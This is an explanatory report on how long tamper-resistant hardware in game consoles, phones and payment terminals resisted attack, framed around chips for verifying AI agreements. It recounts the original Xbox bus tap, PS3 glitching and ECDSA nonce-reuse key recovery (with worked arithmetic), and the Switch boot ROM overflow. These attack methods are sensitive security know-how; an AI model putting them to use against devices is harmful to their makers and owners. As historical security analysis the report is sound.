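# How long the secure hardware in game consoles, phones and payment terminals held out

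## What the hardware protects, who attacks it, and how to count the time

Secure hardware is circuitry that enforces a maker's rules on a device after it has been sold. Game consoles, smartphones and card payment terminals all contain it. Their chips block software that the maker has not approved, and they store cryptographic keys that are meant to be unreadable from outside the chip. In the twenty-five years since Microsoft's first Xbox went on sale in late 2001, hobbyists, academics, companies and criminals have attacked this kind of hardware. Many published what they did, which created a public record of how well the protection lasts.

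Some proposals for verifying agreements on AI rely on chips that a state would keep on its own territory and that would have to withstand that state's attacks for ten years. The history of attacks on consumer devices is close to a public test of whether chips can hold out that long, though most of the attackers had fewer resources than a state.

### The attacker has the device on a bench

PC security usually protects the owner from outsiders. Console makers, however, worry less about theft of a user's data than about copied games and altered software, so they lock the system against the user, according to the PlayStation researchers Specter and ChendoChap in Help Net Security's *Inside console security*. Their reason is commercial. Anderson (2020), in the textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance*, writes of "business models that make their customers the enemy". 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit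 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an attendee's account of Tony Chen's talk on the security of Microsoft's Xbox One, reports that makers price consoles below what they cost to build and earn the money back on games.

*17 Mistakes Microsoft made in the Xbox Security System* (Steil, 2005) lists four things Microsoft wanted to block on the first Xbox: running Linux, running home-made programs, playing copied games, and selling games without a licence. One mechanism had to stop all four, so people with no interest in piracy tried to break the same mechanism that blocked it. Witchel's university lecture slides, *Security*, note that the Linux developers wanted a method that would not also allow illegal games, but could not find one.

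Phones face two kinds of attacker. One is the owner, who may want to install software the maker has not approved, much as on a console, although Specter and ChendoChap consider phones somewhat less closed in this respect. The more serious attacker has someone else's phone and wants the data on it. This may be a thief, a police laboratory or a forensic firm that sells unlocking as a service.

A payment terminal protects customers' PINs and the keys that secure card transactions. It stands in a shop, where a dishonest merchant or a criminal with a few hours alone can open it. The merchant, the customer and the bank have different interests, and Anderson advises designers to work out what happens when each attacks the others. The terminal's defence follows that of bank security modules, in which opening the lid cuts power to the memory that holds the keys and so erases them. A case with sensors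 that trigger this erasure is called a tamper-responding enclosure.

In all these situations, the attacker has time alone with the device. Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance*, call unsupervised access the critical question. If a bank keeps a security module in a guarded room and watches the service engineer, fairly simple protection may be enough. A console buyer has no guard to deal with. He can also buy several consoles, ruin some while learning, and try again next year with better tools.

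In 1991, IBM engineers proposed sorting attackers into clever outsiders with modest equipment, knowledgeable insiders with good equipment, and funded organisations that can assemble teams. Anderson now finds this scheme a bit dated, because outsiders can rent the equipment that funded organisations use, and university groups do work that once needed a national laboratory. For consumer devices, sorting attackers by what they want is more useful. Hobbyists and academics want to run their own code or be the first to break a device, and they tend to publish. Sellers of modchips, the small circuits that customers add to a console to defeat its protection, want a product that works on every unit. Forensic firms want data from a particular phone. They have good reason to keep their methods secret, as do criminals who tamper with payment terminals.

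Makers design their defences with such people in mind. According to 3mdeb, Chen wanted an attack on the Xbox One to cost more than about ten games, or $600. That threshold makes sense for a games business, but it is very low for an attacker with funding.

### How a chip checks its own software

Nearly all of these devices rest on two pieces of mathematics. A hash function H turns a file of any size into a short number, such as one of 256 bits, in such a way that nobody can in practice find a second file with the same number. A digital signature then ties that number to the maker. In the RSA scheme the maker publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third number, d, secret. To sign a file m, the maker computes

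s = H(m)^d mod n

and ships s along with the file. The device computes s^e mod n and accepts the file only if the answer equals H(m). (Real systems pad the hash first.) The device needs only n and e, which are public, so an attacker who reads every bit of the checking code still cannot sign anything.

Older or cheaper designs use a single secret key for both locking and checking. Huang (2002) points out in *Keeping Secrets in Hardware* that every original Xbox contained the same secret, so anyone who read it out of one console had it for all of them. Instead of using signatures, a maker could store the hash of the approved software in the chip. But Steil observes that the maker could then never update that software, because any new version has a different hash.

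The Xbox 360, Microsoft's second console, makes a good worked example. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on circuit boards, set out its start-up in detail. In simplified form it goes like this:

1. Power comes on, and the processor runs the boot ROM. This is the first code a chip runs, and the factory fixes it in the silicon. The boot ROM fetches a second program, the loader, from a separate memory chip, decrypts it into memory inside the processor, and checks Microsoft's RSA signature on it.
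2. The loader reads the fuses, tiny links in the chip that can change state once and never change back. They record which updates the console has received. If the loader is older than the fuses allow, start-up can stop here. Otherwise the loader switches on the main memory, along with an engine that encrypts what the processor stores there.
3. A further loader checks and decrypts the core of the operating system, compares version numbers with the fuses a second time, and applies the updates.
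4. The operating system starts, with a hypervisor beneath it. The hypervisor is a layer of software that restricts what the operating system itself can do. On this console it ensures that no area of memory is both writable and executable, and it checks a program's signature before letting the program run.

This sequence is called a chain of trust because each stage checks the next before running it. The root of trust is the part everything else relies on, usually the boot ROM and the keys in the chip. iPhones also work this way. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes a boot ROM that contains Apple's public key and checks the next program, iBoot, which then checks the core of the operating system.

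The hypervisor never lets memory that accepts data run as code, which blocks a common attack. Attackers often hide instructions in data, such as a saved game, and then exploit a programming error to make the processor run them. On the PlayStation 5, the hypervisor also rejects any attempt to alter the core of the operating system, even by an attacker who already controls that core. Specter and ChendoChap explain that the PlayStation 4 had no such layer and that most of its security depended on the core alone.

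Many newer devices add a security processor, a small separate processor inside the larger chip that holds the keys and controls start-up. Other parts of the chip can have it use a key but cannot read the key. On the Xbox 360, the main processor could read important secrets, so anyone who took it over could read them too. Harrison and colleagues say the Xbox One's separate security processor corrected a major weakness. Apple's equivalent, the Secure Enclave, runs its own software and has its own checked start-up. It protects the keys that encrypt a phone's data and limits how many times anyone can guess the passcode.

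A chip with a protected key can also let a remote party check which software the device loaded, a process called attestation. The chip records the hash of each stage as it starts and signs the list, and the remote party verifies the signature with the matching public key. Witchel's slides warn that a good starting state is often not enough to keep a system secure while it runs, because an attacker may later exploit an error in approved software to take it over.

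A flaw is worse the earlier it occurs in the chain, because an attacker who gains control at one stage can skip every later check. The earlier stages remain sound. If the flaw is in the operating system or a loader, the maker can sign and send out a corrected version, and the fuses can stop the attacker from going back to the faulty one. The boot ROM has no earlier stage to check it, and no update can change it. The maker can correct the design for future chips, but every chip already sold keeps the flaw. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* describes a boot ROM attack of this kind, which can't be patched and allows unsigned code to load at every level. Because boot ROM flaws can't be fixed in chips already sold, makers keep the boot ROM small enough to review line by line. The Xbox One's contains roughly 19 kilobytes of executable code, according to Semiconductor Engineering's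 *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*.

### Four families of physical attack

Many defeats require only a programming error and a cable. When the software is sound, or when attackers cannot get a copy to study, they turn to the hardware.

Listening on wires is the cheapest approach. A circuit board carries data between chips on metal tracks, and anyone who can solder a probe to a track can record the data or replace it. According to *SoK*, the later conference version of Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor's survey, the features on a board are between a hundred and a million times larger than those on a chip, and the tools are correspondingly cheaper. Huang chose to tap a bus on the first Xbox instead of opening the chip, which he considered difficult, expensive and slow. Designers respond by encrypting and signing whatever leaves the processor. Chen's team treated every pin of the processor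 as exposed and every other component, including the main memory, as hostile.

Glitching, or fault injection, briefly disturbs a chip so that it makes a mistake. Anderson and Kuhn explain that signals take time to travel through each transistor and its connections, and the clock normally allows enough time for the slowest. A clock pulse that is much too short, or a sudden dip in the supply voltage, affects some transistors but not others, so the processor carries out a different instruction from the one in its program. The attacker cannot predict which disturbance will cause which error, but can restart the device repeatedly, shifting the timing slightly each time, until a useful error occurs. The natural target is the end of a signature check. However good the cryptography, a single instruction usually stops the device if the signature is wrong, and a chip that skips that instruction goes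 on to run the attacker's software. Defences include repeating the check several times with random delays in between, and filtering the power and reset lines inside the chip.

A side channel is information that leaks from a chip's behaviour while it works correctly. Timing is the simplest example. If a program compares a 16-byte guess with a secret value one byte at a time and stops at the first difference, a guess with a correct first byte takes slightly longer to fail. The attacker can therefore find each byte separately, in at most 256 × 16 = 4,096 attempts, instead of searching 256^16 possibilities (a 39-digit number). Power consumption leaks information too, because different instructions draw different amounts of current. In 1998 Paul Kocher announced differential power analysis, which uses signal processing to recover keys from power measurements. Anderson recalls that every smartcard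 then on the market was highly vulnerable, and that the industry lost a couple of years developing countermeasures.

Invasive attacks open the chip's package and read or alter the circuit itself. Opening the package is easy. In 1996 Anderson and Kuhn stripped the packaging from a working smartcard chip with $30 of supplies. After that the attacker needs fine probes, an electron microscope or a focused ion beam machine, which can cut tracks on a chip and lay down new ones. Such machines cost several million dollars in 1996, but low-budget attackers could already rent time on them. In 2020 Anderson put the rent at about $100 an hour. He also quotes a price of 30 cents per gate for reverse engineering in China, or about $30,000 for a typical smartcard. A console or phone processor is far larger to map, with a billion transistors or more.

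The boundaries between these families are somewhat blurred. In 2002 Anderson and Sergei Skorobogatov showed that light from a camera flash, focused through a microscope, could cause faults in selected transistors of an exposed chip. They called the method semi-invasive because it removes the package but leaves the chip's own protective layer intact. Harrison and colleagues draw the boundaries differently, grouping glitching and side channels with attacks on the board because the chip itself stays untouched.

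Many designers, including Microsoft's for the Xbox One, assume that nobody will pay for an invasive attack, so they don't plan for one. Harrison and colleagues accept this assumption for most products but say it fails for critical systems that a state might attack. A console's survival for years therefore mainly shows that it resists cheaper methods.

### Four events that all count as "broken"

In 2019, the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 had been on sale for nearly six years, and Chen (2019) wrote in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* that hackers had not cracked either console to enable piracy or cheating. Yet Specter and ChendoChap explain that the PlayStation 4's security processor could not prevent attackers from running their own code in the core of the operating system. Whether the PlayStation 4 had held out depends on what counts as a break, and news reports use the same words for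 at least four different events. In the table, "firmware" means the system software that the maker installs and updates.

| Event | What the attacker can do | Which devices it affects | What the maker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own code on old firmware | Run unapproved programs on a device that lacks the latest update | Those that never took the update, or that can go back to an older version | Block the way back, for instance with fuses |
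| Own code on current firmware | Run unapproved programs on a fully updated device | Potentially every unit of the model, until the next update | Issue an update |
| Defeat of the root of trust | Replace any software that loads after the boot ROM | Every chip with the same flaw, for life | Change the design of future chips |
| Extraction of the keys | Decrypt the maker's software, or imitate the device elsewhere | All units if they share the key, one unit if each has its own | Replace or revoke the keys, where the system allows it |

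Not all attackers go through the rows in order. Someone who listens on a wire may obtain a key before running any code. Another attacker may defeat the boot ROM and still be unable to read keys that a security processor uses but never releases. For attestation, key extraction is the worst of the four events, because the thief can sign false statements about what a device is running, or statements about a device that does not exist.

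How far an attack spreads also matters. A class break is an attack that, once developed, works on every device of a model. Anderson gives the example of satellite-TV cards, many of which shared one secret key, so a pirate who broke one could sell counterfeits in quantity, whereas breaking one bank card exposes a single account. An attack that anybody can download reaches more consoles than one that requires an hour of soldering on each, even if the soldering defeats a deeper layer. Makers often revise the hardware during a product's life, so an attack that breaks the launch model may fail on units sold three years later.

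### Time to public break

The time to public break is the time from a product's launch to the first published defeat of a stated layer of its protection. The figure means little without a stated layer. For example, the Xbox One's boot ROM lasted about twelve years, but that figure applies only to the boot ROM.

The figure is only an upper limit on how long a device really resisted. Write L for the date of launch, A for the date when capable people start a serious attack, F for their first success, and P for the first publication. Then

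P − L = (A − L) + (F − A) + (P − F).

Only the middle term, F − A, measures resistance.

The first term can be long. Smartcards went into mobile phones from the late 1980s. Anderson writes that while this was their main use, they had no capable and motivated opponents, because subscribers who broke their own cards could only charge calls to their own accounts. The cards looked secure for years because hardly anyone had tried to break them. That changed in 1993, when a satellite broadcaster encrypted "Star Trek", which viewers across Europe had been watching for years, and many computer science students began studying smartcards.

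The last term, P − F, is harder to observe because people who profit from a break have little reason to announce it. One example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government proposed in 1993 and protected with unusual care. Researchers soon discredited it publicly by exposing a flaw in its protocol. Anderson and Kuhn had reliable information that at least one American chipmaker had also reverse-engineered the chip itself shortly after its launch.

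For a device that nobody has publicly broken, P is still in the future. After eight years without a public break, we know that the time to public break exceeds eight years, but we can't set a minimum on the real resistance because F may already have passed.

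## Secrets lost without opening the chip: the first Xbox, PlayStation 2 and PlayStation 3

The first Xbox launched in late 2001. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, then a doctoral student at MIT, got one for Christmas. His memo explaining how he read out its secret start-up code is dated 26 May 2002, and was published about six months after the launch. He developed the equipment in three weeks of his spare time.

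### The first Xbox: a secret key on a fast bus

The Xbox was mostly an ordinary PC with a standard Intel processor. Such a processor normally reads its first instructions from flash memory, which anybody with a soldering iron can replace, so Microsoft needed fixed start-up code inside a chip. Steil explains that the processor was the ideal place, but that a custom one would have cost much more than a standard one. Microsoft instead put the code in the southbridge, a support chip that was already custom-made for the console.

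Space in that chip was expensive too, and the code had to fit into 512 bytes, too few for an RSA signature check. The boot block, as Huang calls these 512 bytes, instead held a secret 128-bit key for a compact cipher called RC4. It used the key to decrypt a loader stored in flash memory, and the loader decrypted the core of the operating system. RC4 encrypts and decrypts with the same key, so anyone who learned it could write a loader that the console would accept.

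Every time the Xbox started, its processor fetched the boot block from the southbridge, unencrypted, over metal tracks on the circuit board. Microsoft's developers thought the connection was too fast for anyone to record, as a former employee later confirmed to Steil's group. They had been more careful with the main memory, where the boot code never wrote the key.

Huang began by copying the flash memory. At the address where a PC processor starts, he found what looked like working start-up code, including a decryption routine. When he ran this routine on the rest of the memory, he got noise. He overwrote the code and the console still started, so the real start-up code had to be somewhere else.

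Huang thought the false code was a clever decoy. According to Steil, it was an old version of the boot block that Microsoft's build tools had included by accident, and apparently nobody looked at the finished file before the consoles shipped. Steil is probably right, since the code helped Huang, who used it as a template for putting the captured fragments of the real boot block in order.

Huang considered five ways of reading the real code. Opening the southbridge would have required an electron microscope and a laboratory able to strip the chip layer by layer. Tapping the main memory meant connecting to 128 data lines, using four adapters at about $600 each. The connection between the southbridge and its neighbouring chip had only ten distinct signals, and its specification was public. A commercial analyser for it cost more than $25,000, not counting the instrument needed to run it. Huang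 instead designed a small adapter board, which a manufacturer made for $33, and soldered it to the tracks. He connected the board to an FPGA (a chip whose circuitry the user can configure) left over from his thesis work. A suitable new one cost about $50.

The recording contained data but no addresses, so Huang could not tell where in it the key was. He tried each run of 16 bytes as the key and checked the statistics of the output, which stopped resembling noise when he tried the right key.

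Huang estimates the cost at around $50 per board. Steil gives more credit to the excellent resources of MIT's hardware laboratory and uses the case to warn designers that hobbyists may have access to a university's equipment. Both can be right, because the parts were cheap but few people in 2002 could have designed a circuit to capture data at that speed. Once one person had done so, nobody else needed the skill, because every Xbox used the same key.

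### The first Xbox: two boot blocks that failed

The boot block did contain a check on the loader. After decrypting it, the code compared the last four bytes with a fixed number. This would work with a cipher in which each byte affects the decryption of all the bytes after it, because any alteration would then spoil the ending. RC4 has no such property. It generates a stream of key bytes k₁, k₂, k₃ and so on, and combines each with one byte of the encrypted file:

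pᵢ = cᵢ XOR kᵢ

Here c is the encrypted byte, p is the decrypted byte, and XOR is a bit-by-bit comparison. Changing one c changes only the matching p, so an attacker could rewrite the rest of the loader, leave the last four bytes alone, and pass the check. According to Steil, the old version of the boot block used a different cipher, RC5, for which the check made sense. Microsoft seems to have switched ciphers without noticing that the check would no longer work.

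Sellers of modchips could now supply altered system software. Their first products needed 31 soldered wires. Then people noticed that a console with no flash memory looked for an external chip, a feature that the factory used to load the software the first time. Modchips using this feature needed nine wires, and some later ones needed no soldering.

Another cost-saving measure led to a second break, which did not require the key. Microsoft bought memory chips of uneven quality, so the console had to test its memory at every start and slow it down if necessary. The code for this did not fit into the 512-byte boot block, so Microsoft stored it in flash memory as a list of simple, unencrypted commands that the boot block carried out. An anonymous hacker called visor realised that an attacker could add commands to the list.

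If the check on the loader failed, the boot block was supposed to switch itself off and halt the processor by running past the last possible memory address. AMD processors stop when this happens, but Intel processors continue from address zero. Microsoft had changed from AMD to Intel during development and evidently never retested this. visor used the command list to place an instruction at address zero, then made the check fail on purpose. An addendum to Huang's May 2002 memo already describes a weakness in the command list, which he credits to visor.

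Microsoft responded to Huang by scrapping thousands of finished southbridges and making new ones with a different key and a real hash. Members of the Xbox Linux Project, a group that wanted to run Linux on the console, read out the new boot block within two weeks of its appearance. They exploited a setting left over from 1980s PCs that forces one bit of every memory address to zero. This made the processor start from ordinary flash memory, where the group had put its own program, while the boot block remained switched on and readable. The new hash was also faulty. Microsoft had built it from a cipher called TEA, which a standard textbook warned against using in this way, and flipping two particular bits together left the result unchanged.

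visor's method still worked on the new chips, because Microsoft had finished the revision before the flaw came to light. Fixing it would have meant scrapping the southbridges a second time, and Microsoft decided against the expense. Steil believes that a second revision would have made modchips virtually impossible.

His paper also shows how long even hackers who favour openness may keep a success to themselves. The Linux group did not explain how it had read the second boot block until 2005, when the Xbox 360 was replacing the console. It also found another way to switch off the first boot block, which it kept secret in case Microsoft fixed a similar flaw that was already public. In January 2003 the group had a working attack that used altered saved games. It published the attack in July, after failing to persuade Microsoft to permit Linux in exchange for silence. The delay before publication,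 P − F, was six months for the saved-game attack and considerably longer for the other two.

Huang recommended that designers trust no bus and put a public-key signature check in the boot block, where an attacker could read it without learning a secret. He noted that an attacker might still alter a program in main memory after it had passed the check.

### PlayStation 2: bypassed early, read out in 2026

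Huang's example of that weakness was the PlayStation 2, which Sony launched in 2000. An attack on it was known by May 2002 and was rumoured to work by changing programs in the console's memory as they ran.

The PlayStation 2 has a security chip called MechaCon, which controls the disc drive and authenticates encrypted game data, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Sikerült a PlayStation 2 MechaCon chipjének feltörése* (2026). It also handles the encryption of memory cards and certain program files. Pirates did not need to know how the chip worked or what keys it held, because a modchip only has to make the rest of the console behave as if the disc had passed authentication.

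The PlayStation 2 security chip's secrets stayed hidden from the public for 26 years. On 13 September 2026 a Canadian hobbyist who uses the name DiscoStarslayer announced that he had read out the chip after four years of work. Tom's Hardware's *Original Sony PlayStation 2 security chip 'broken wide open' after 26 years* describes the method. He dissolved the package with chemicals, photographed the circuit through a microscope, and recovered the stored program from the images. He called this copy "dirty", but it was good enough for a collaborator, Libby, to find a programming error. Exploiting that error made it possible to extract the chip's firmware.

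This is the only case in this section in which the attacker opened the chip, but the final step was still a software attack. The attacker used a microscope to recover the chip's program, then exploited a mistake in it. The result applies to one version of MechaCon, the CXP102064, which Sony used in early models of the console. Later versions may differ.

The 26 years mostly reflect a lack of interest in attacking the chip. If DiscoStarslayer began in about 2022, then A − L for his attempt was about 22 years and F − A was four. Others may have tried earlier and failed, or succeeded and kept quiet. He wanted to preserve and repair old hardware, and to help people emulate the console and some related arcade machines. Somebody who wanted to play copied games in 2002 could buy a modchip, and had no reason to spend years working on the chip with acid and a microscope. Four years of a hobbyist's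 time is a better guide to the chip's resistance, although he was using 2020s tools on a chip from around 2000.

The date that matters depends on the chip's job. As a barrier to copied discs, MechaCon failed when the first modchip worked. For a chip used in attestation, only the reading of its secrets would have mattered. The bypass and the read-out were more than twenty years apart on the PlayStation 2 but within the same six months on the first Xbox, because reading the Xbox's key was a way to get past the check.

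### PlayStation 3: a glitch on the memory bus

The PlayStation 3, launched in late 2006, had much stronger protection than its predecessor. Its main chip, Cell, combines a central processor with eight smaller ones. Each smaller processor can enter an isolated mode, in which the hardware loads and verifies an encrypted program and then closes off that processor's memory from the rest of the chip. Sony used a processor in this mode as the security processor, which decrypted and checked software. A hypervisor ran beneath the operating system.

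Sony also let owners install Linux through an option called OtherOS. Lawson (2010) explains in *How the Playstation 3 Hypervisor Was Hacked* that Linux ran under the hypervisor, which denied it access to some hardware, including the graphics chip.

In January 2010 George Hotz, a 20-year-old already known for unlocking the iPhone, announced that he had broken the PlayStation 3's hypervisor. He told The Register that the work took five weeks (*Once impenetrable PS3 cracked wide open*, 2010). He spent the first three trying to reach the console's memory directly, then settled on a combination of software and a glitch.

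A hypervisor keeps page tables, which list the memory areas that each program may use. Hotz's software, running under Linux, requested an area of memory and then returned it. The hypervisor marked the area as free and tried to delete the entry that gave Linux access. At that moment, a circuit that Hotz had added disturbed the connection to the memory chips, and the deletion failed. Linux could still read and alter the area, although the hypervisor could now reuse it. Hotz then had the hypervisor create new page tables until one was stored there. He edited that table to give himself access to all the memory, including the hypervisor's own.

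The attack took about 15 minutes, often failed, and left the isolated processors untouched. In *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail*, a talk by the hacker group fail0verflow, Bushing, Sven and colleagues (2010) called it "kind of an academic hack" because few people knew what to do with a copy of the hypervisor once they had it.

Threatpost's *Inside the PlayStation 3 Exploit* reports Lawson's opinion that Sony had secured the console very well and that this kind of attack is quite difficult to defend against. However, the Xbox 360, released a year earlier, already had a defence that Sony did not use. It encrypts and hashes protected areas of its memory, which Bushing and colleagues say prevents a whole range of attacks on the memory connection. PS3 Developer wiki's *Vulnerabilities* lists Hotz's glitch as impossible to patch and credits a hacker with repeating it in 2025 on a late model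 of the PS3.

### PlayStation 3: the number that should have changed

In August 2010 a USB device called PSJailbreak appeared. It exploited a programming error in the operating system to let people play copied games. The hypervisor and the isolated processors remained intact but did little to prevent this, because the hypervisor did not check whether programs had a valid signature. Sony soon corrected the error, but fail0verflow had already used it to get into the operating system and study the rest of the console from there.

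The group presented its results in Berlin on 29 December 2010. Sony encrypted its programs so that outsiders could not search them for mistakes, but anyone who controlled the operating system could have an isolated processor decrypt them. The group found a routine in one of the decrypted loaders that copied a list into the isolated memory without checking the length given in the list. By supplying a list with a false length, the group overwrote the loader with its own code, which then read out the keys stored in that memory.

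These keys decrypted software. To sign software, the group needed Sony's private key, which no console contains. Sony revealed it through a mistake in its signatures.

The signatures use a scheme called ECDSA. The signer has a private key d. To sign a file, the signer computes its hash h and chooses a secret random number k, which must be different for every signature. From k comes a public number r: the signer multiplies a fixed point on an elliptic curve by k and takes the first coordinate of the result. The signer then calculates

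s = (h + d·r)/k (mod n)

where n is a fixed public prime number. The signature is the pair (r, s). Working backwards from r to k is the hard problem that protects the scheme, and nobody knows how to do it for numbers of realistic size. The formula for s is ordinary arithmetic, but it has two unknowns, d and k. A second signature adds an equation and also another unknown, the new k, so an attacker who collects signatures never has enough equations.

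Sony used the same k every time. The same k always gives the same r, so the repetition is plain to anyone who compares two signatures. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the term d·r:

s₁ − s₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/k (mod n)

Rearranging gives k, and putting k back into the first equation gives the private key:

k = (h₁ − h₂)/(s₁ − s₂) (mod n)

d = (k·s₁ − h₁)/r (mod n)

Small numbers show it working. Let n = 19, so that only remainders after division by 19 matter. Dividing by 5 then means multiplying by 4, because 5 × 4 = 20, which leaves remainder 1. Suppose the signer's secrets are d = 7 and k = 5. On a small textbook curve with 19 points, k = 5 gives r = 9. The signer has two files with hashes 12 and 4. Since d·r = 63, which leaves remainder 6, the signatures are

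s₁ = (12 + 6)/5 = 18 × 4 = 72, which leaves 15

s₂ = (4 + 6)/5 = 10 × 4 = 40, which leaves 2

An attacker sees the signatures (9, 15) and (9, 2) and can compute both hashes from the files. Dividing by 13 means multiplying by 3, because 13 × 3 = 39, which again leaves 1. So

k = (12 − 4)/(15 − 2) = 8 × 3 = 24, which leaves 5

d = (5 × 15 − 12)/9 = 63/9 = 7

The attacker has both secrets. With numbers of realistic size the steps are identical, and a computer completes them at once.

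Tamper resistance in the console could not have prevented this, because the lost key was never in the console. Any device that signs this way has the same weakness if its source of random numbers is faulty. If a chip signed two attestations with the same k, anyone who collected both could compute the chip's key.

Bushing and colleagues could now sign the core of the operating system, software packages and the lists that Sony used to block old software, but they did not yet have the keys for games or the hypervisor. Within days, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011), Hotz published the console's root key, which can make any program look as if Sony had signed it. Sony corrected the repeated number in firmware version 3.56, but it could not replace two of the loaders at the start of the chain in consoles already sold. Blocking old software did not work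 well either, because the console read its early start-up programs once to run them and again to verify them. An attacker could therefore supply an old version first and the current one second.

### Whether the removal of Linux brought on the attack

The PlayStation 3 went more than three years without a public break, much longer than its rivals. One explanation is that the people best able to break it had no reason to try, because it could already run Linux. *Playstation 3 Hacking* (Steil, 2010) compares how long various devices lasted: eleven days for the iPhone, one month for Nintendo's Wii, four months for the first Xbox, twelve months for the Xbox 360, and four years for the PlayStation 3. Steil argues that hackers mostly want to run Linux or their own programs, and that piracy follows as a side effect. He claims that nobody would ever have broken the console if Sony had kept the Linux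 option.

In September 2009 Sony released a slimmer PlayStation 3 without the option to run Linux, and in April 2010 an update removed the option from older consoles. Owners who refused the update lost access to online services.

| Event | Date | Months after the slim model | Months after the April 2010 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotz announces his glitch | January 2010 | 4 | Before it |
| PSJailbreak appears | August 2010 | 11 | 4 |
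| fail0verflow gives its talk | December 2010 | 15 | 8 |

Steil, a guest at fail0verflow's talk, said the PlayStation 3 held out for twelve months, counting from when Sony closed the console. He gave the same figure for the Xbox 360. PSJailbreak is the hack that most closely matches the PlayStation 3 figure.

The attackers' statements partly support him. GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* reports that fail0verflow gave the loss of Linux as its motive. Members of the group also pointed out that the people who used Linux on the console were hackers, so Sony had annoyed the wrong customers. The group's speed fits this account too, since it gained its foothold no earlier than August and had defeated nearly every protection on its list by December. Because the console fell so quickly to a skilled group, it had probably not faced one before.

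The April update cannot have caused the first break, because Hotz announced his attack before it, and fail0verflow describes the update as Sony's reaction to him. Steil argues that the slim model had already provoked Hotz, but Hotz gave The Register a different reason in January 2010, saying "it's a win for me just to do it". The Linux option had reduced the motive for an attack, but it also gave Hotz a convenient place to launch one, since his software ran under Linux when he attacked the hypervisor.

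PSJailbreak fits the theory even less well. It was a commercial product, and Steil accepts that piracy seems to have been a key motivation. Commenters on his article added that such a product takes months to develop, so the work may well have begun before April.

Some of them also objected to Steil's table. For the Xbox 360, he counts the first attack that let people run their own programs and leaves out the altered disc-drive software that had let people play copied games in 2006. His finding that piracy is only a side effect depends partly on this choice. At the talk he conceded that correlation is not causation. He also has only one example of a console whose maker allowed Linux and then withdrew it.

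Sony also officially supported Linux on the PlayStation 2, and Steil says that no Linux hackers attacked that console. Modchip sellers still attacked it. They would probably have attacked an open PlayStation 3 as well, even if fail0verflow had left it alone and the repeated number had gone unnoticed for longer.

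## Errors in code that cannot be patched: the Nintendo Switch and the iPhone boot ROM

One of the PlayStation 3's loaders copied a list without checking its length, and fail0verflow used the mistake to read out Sony's keys. In January 2018 the same group found a similar mistake in the boot ROM of the Nintendo Switch. This was worse for Nintendo because no update can change a boot ROM. Researchers published two more boot ROM flaws, both in iPhones, in 2019 and 2026. Attackers exploit all three boot ROM flaws through the code or circuitry that handles a USB connection.

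### Recovery modes take in data before they can check it

A new chip reaches the assembly line with no software in its storage, and a device's software can later become corrupted. Makers therefore build a recovery mode into the boot ROM. If the chip finds no valid software, or if someone forces it into this mode, it waits for a computer to send a program over USB. It is supposed to run only programs signed by the maker.

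The chip has to receive a program before it can check the signature, and receiving one over USB takes a lot of code. That code has to handle the computer's requests for the device's identity, supported settings and current state, which may come again in the middle of a transfer. These requests are unsigned, so the boot ROM responds to them from any computer. *Vulnerability Disclosure* (Temkin, 2018) reports that the boot ROM on Nvidia's Tegra chips reads the whole unverified program into memory before it checks anything. An attacker who finds a mistake in the USB code can therefore already have a program in memory.

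Recovery mode also runs very early. When a Tegra chip starts, its boot ROM can read the keys stored in the fuses, and it locks them only just before it passes control to the next program. Someone who takes over in recovery mode can therefore still read the keys.

### The Switch: a limit applied after the copy

The Switch went on sale in March 2017. Roussel-Tarbouriech, Menard and colleagues began studying it that month and thought Nintendo had clearly learned from its past mistakes (*Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security*, 2019). The operating system kept programs apart, gave each one few privileges, randomized the layout of memory, and never let writable memory run as code. Hackers still found a way in through the browser that the console used for Wi-Fi login pages, but Nintendo could patch errors of that kind. It could not patch the boot ROM, which Nvidia had written for the console's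 main chip, the Tegra X1. The chip was a standard product that had been in Nvidia's own Shield TV since 2015.

When a computer sends a USB request, it states the largest reply it will accept, up to 65,535 bytes. The device should send that amount or the amount it has, whichever is smaller. For one type of status request the correct reply is two bytes long, so the chip should copy

min(65,535, 2) = 2 bytes

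into the buffer for outgoing data. Nvidia's code handled most requests correctly. For this one and two others, it took the computer's number as the size of the reply and copied all 65,535 bytes. It applied the limit only afterwards, when deciding how much to send.

A copy of that size runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites the stack, where the processor stores the address of the instruction to return to after finishing a routine. Most of the copied bytes come from the adjacent memory, which holds the attacker's unverified program, so the attacker can choose what replaces that address. When the routine ends, the processor reads the new address and jumps into the attacker's program. Temkin, a member of the hacker group ReSwitched, called this attack Fusée Gelée.

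Phones and PCs make such an attack harder by placing marker values on the stack that reveal an overwrite, separating writable memory from executable memory, and randomising where code and data sit in memory. The Tegra boot ROM had none of these safeguards, apparently because Nvidia wanted to keep it simple and save space. Nintendo had put two of them into the operating system, but they could not stop an attacker who took control of the chip before the operating system loaded.

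fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* uses the same flaw to start Linux. The attacker can skip every signature check and copy out the boot ROM and the keys. The attack doesn't have to touch the console's internal storage, so Nintendo's software cannot tell afterwards that something else has run. That property would matter a great deal to an inspector. The main limits are practical: the attacker needs the device in hand, a USB connection, and the patience to repeat the attack at every start.

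fail0verflow claimed that the flaw gives access to all the console's cryptographic keys, which was a little too broad. The Tegra X1 also contains a small security processor with a secret boot ROM of its own, which the chip can execute but not read out. Roussel-Tarbouriech and colleagues described getting code to run in its high-security mode in 2019. According to Switchbrew's *Switch System Flaws*, a list kept by Switch hackers, several people had found a complete break by late 2018 but nobody published it until January 2021. A circuit that moves data around the chip kept running while the security processor entered its secret ROM. The attackers used this circuit to overwrite return addresses belonging to code they had never seen. The separate processor therefore held out for some months longer in private, and for almost three years longer in public.

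### Many people found the Tegra flaw

Switchbrew credits fail0verflow with the original discovery and lists four other people or groups, plus "many others", who found the flaw independently. fail0verflow considered the error so obvious that someone would inevitably release it. The group reported it to Google, because Android devices also use Tegra chips, and set a 90-day deadline, ending on 25 April 2018. Temkin planned to publish on 15 June, or sooner if another group published first.

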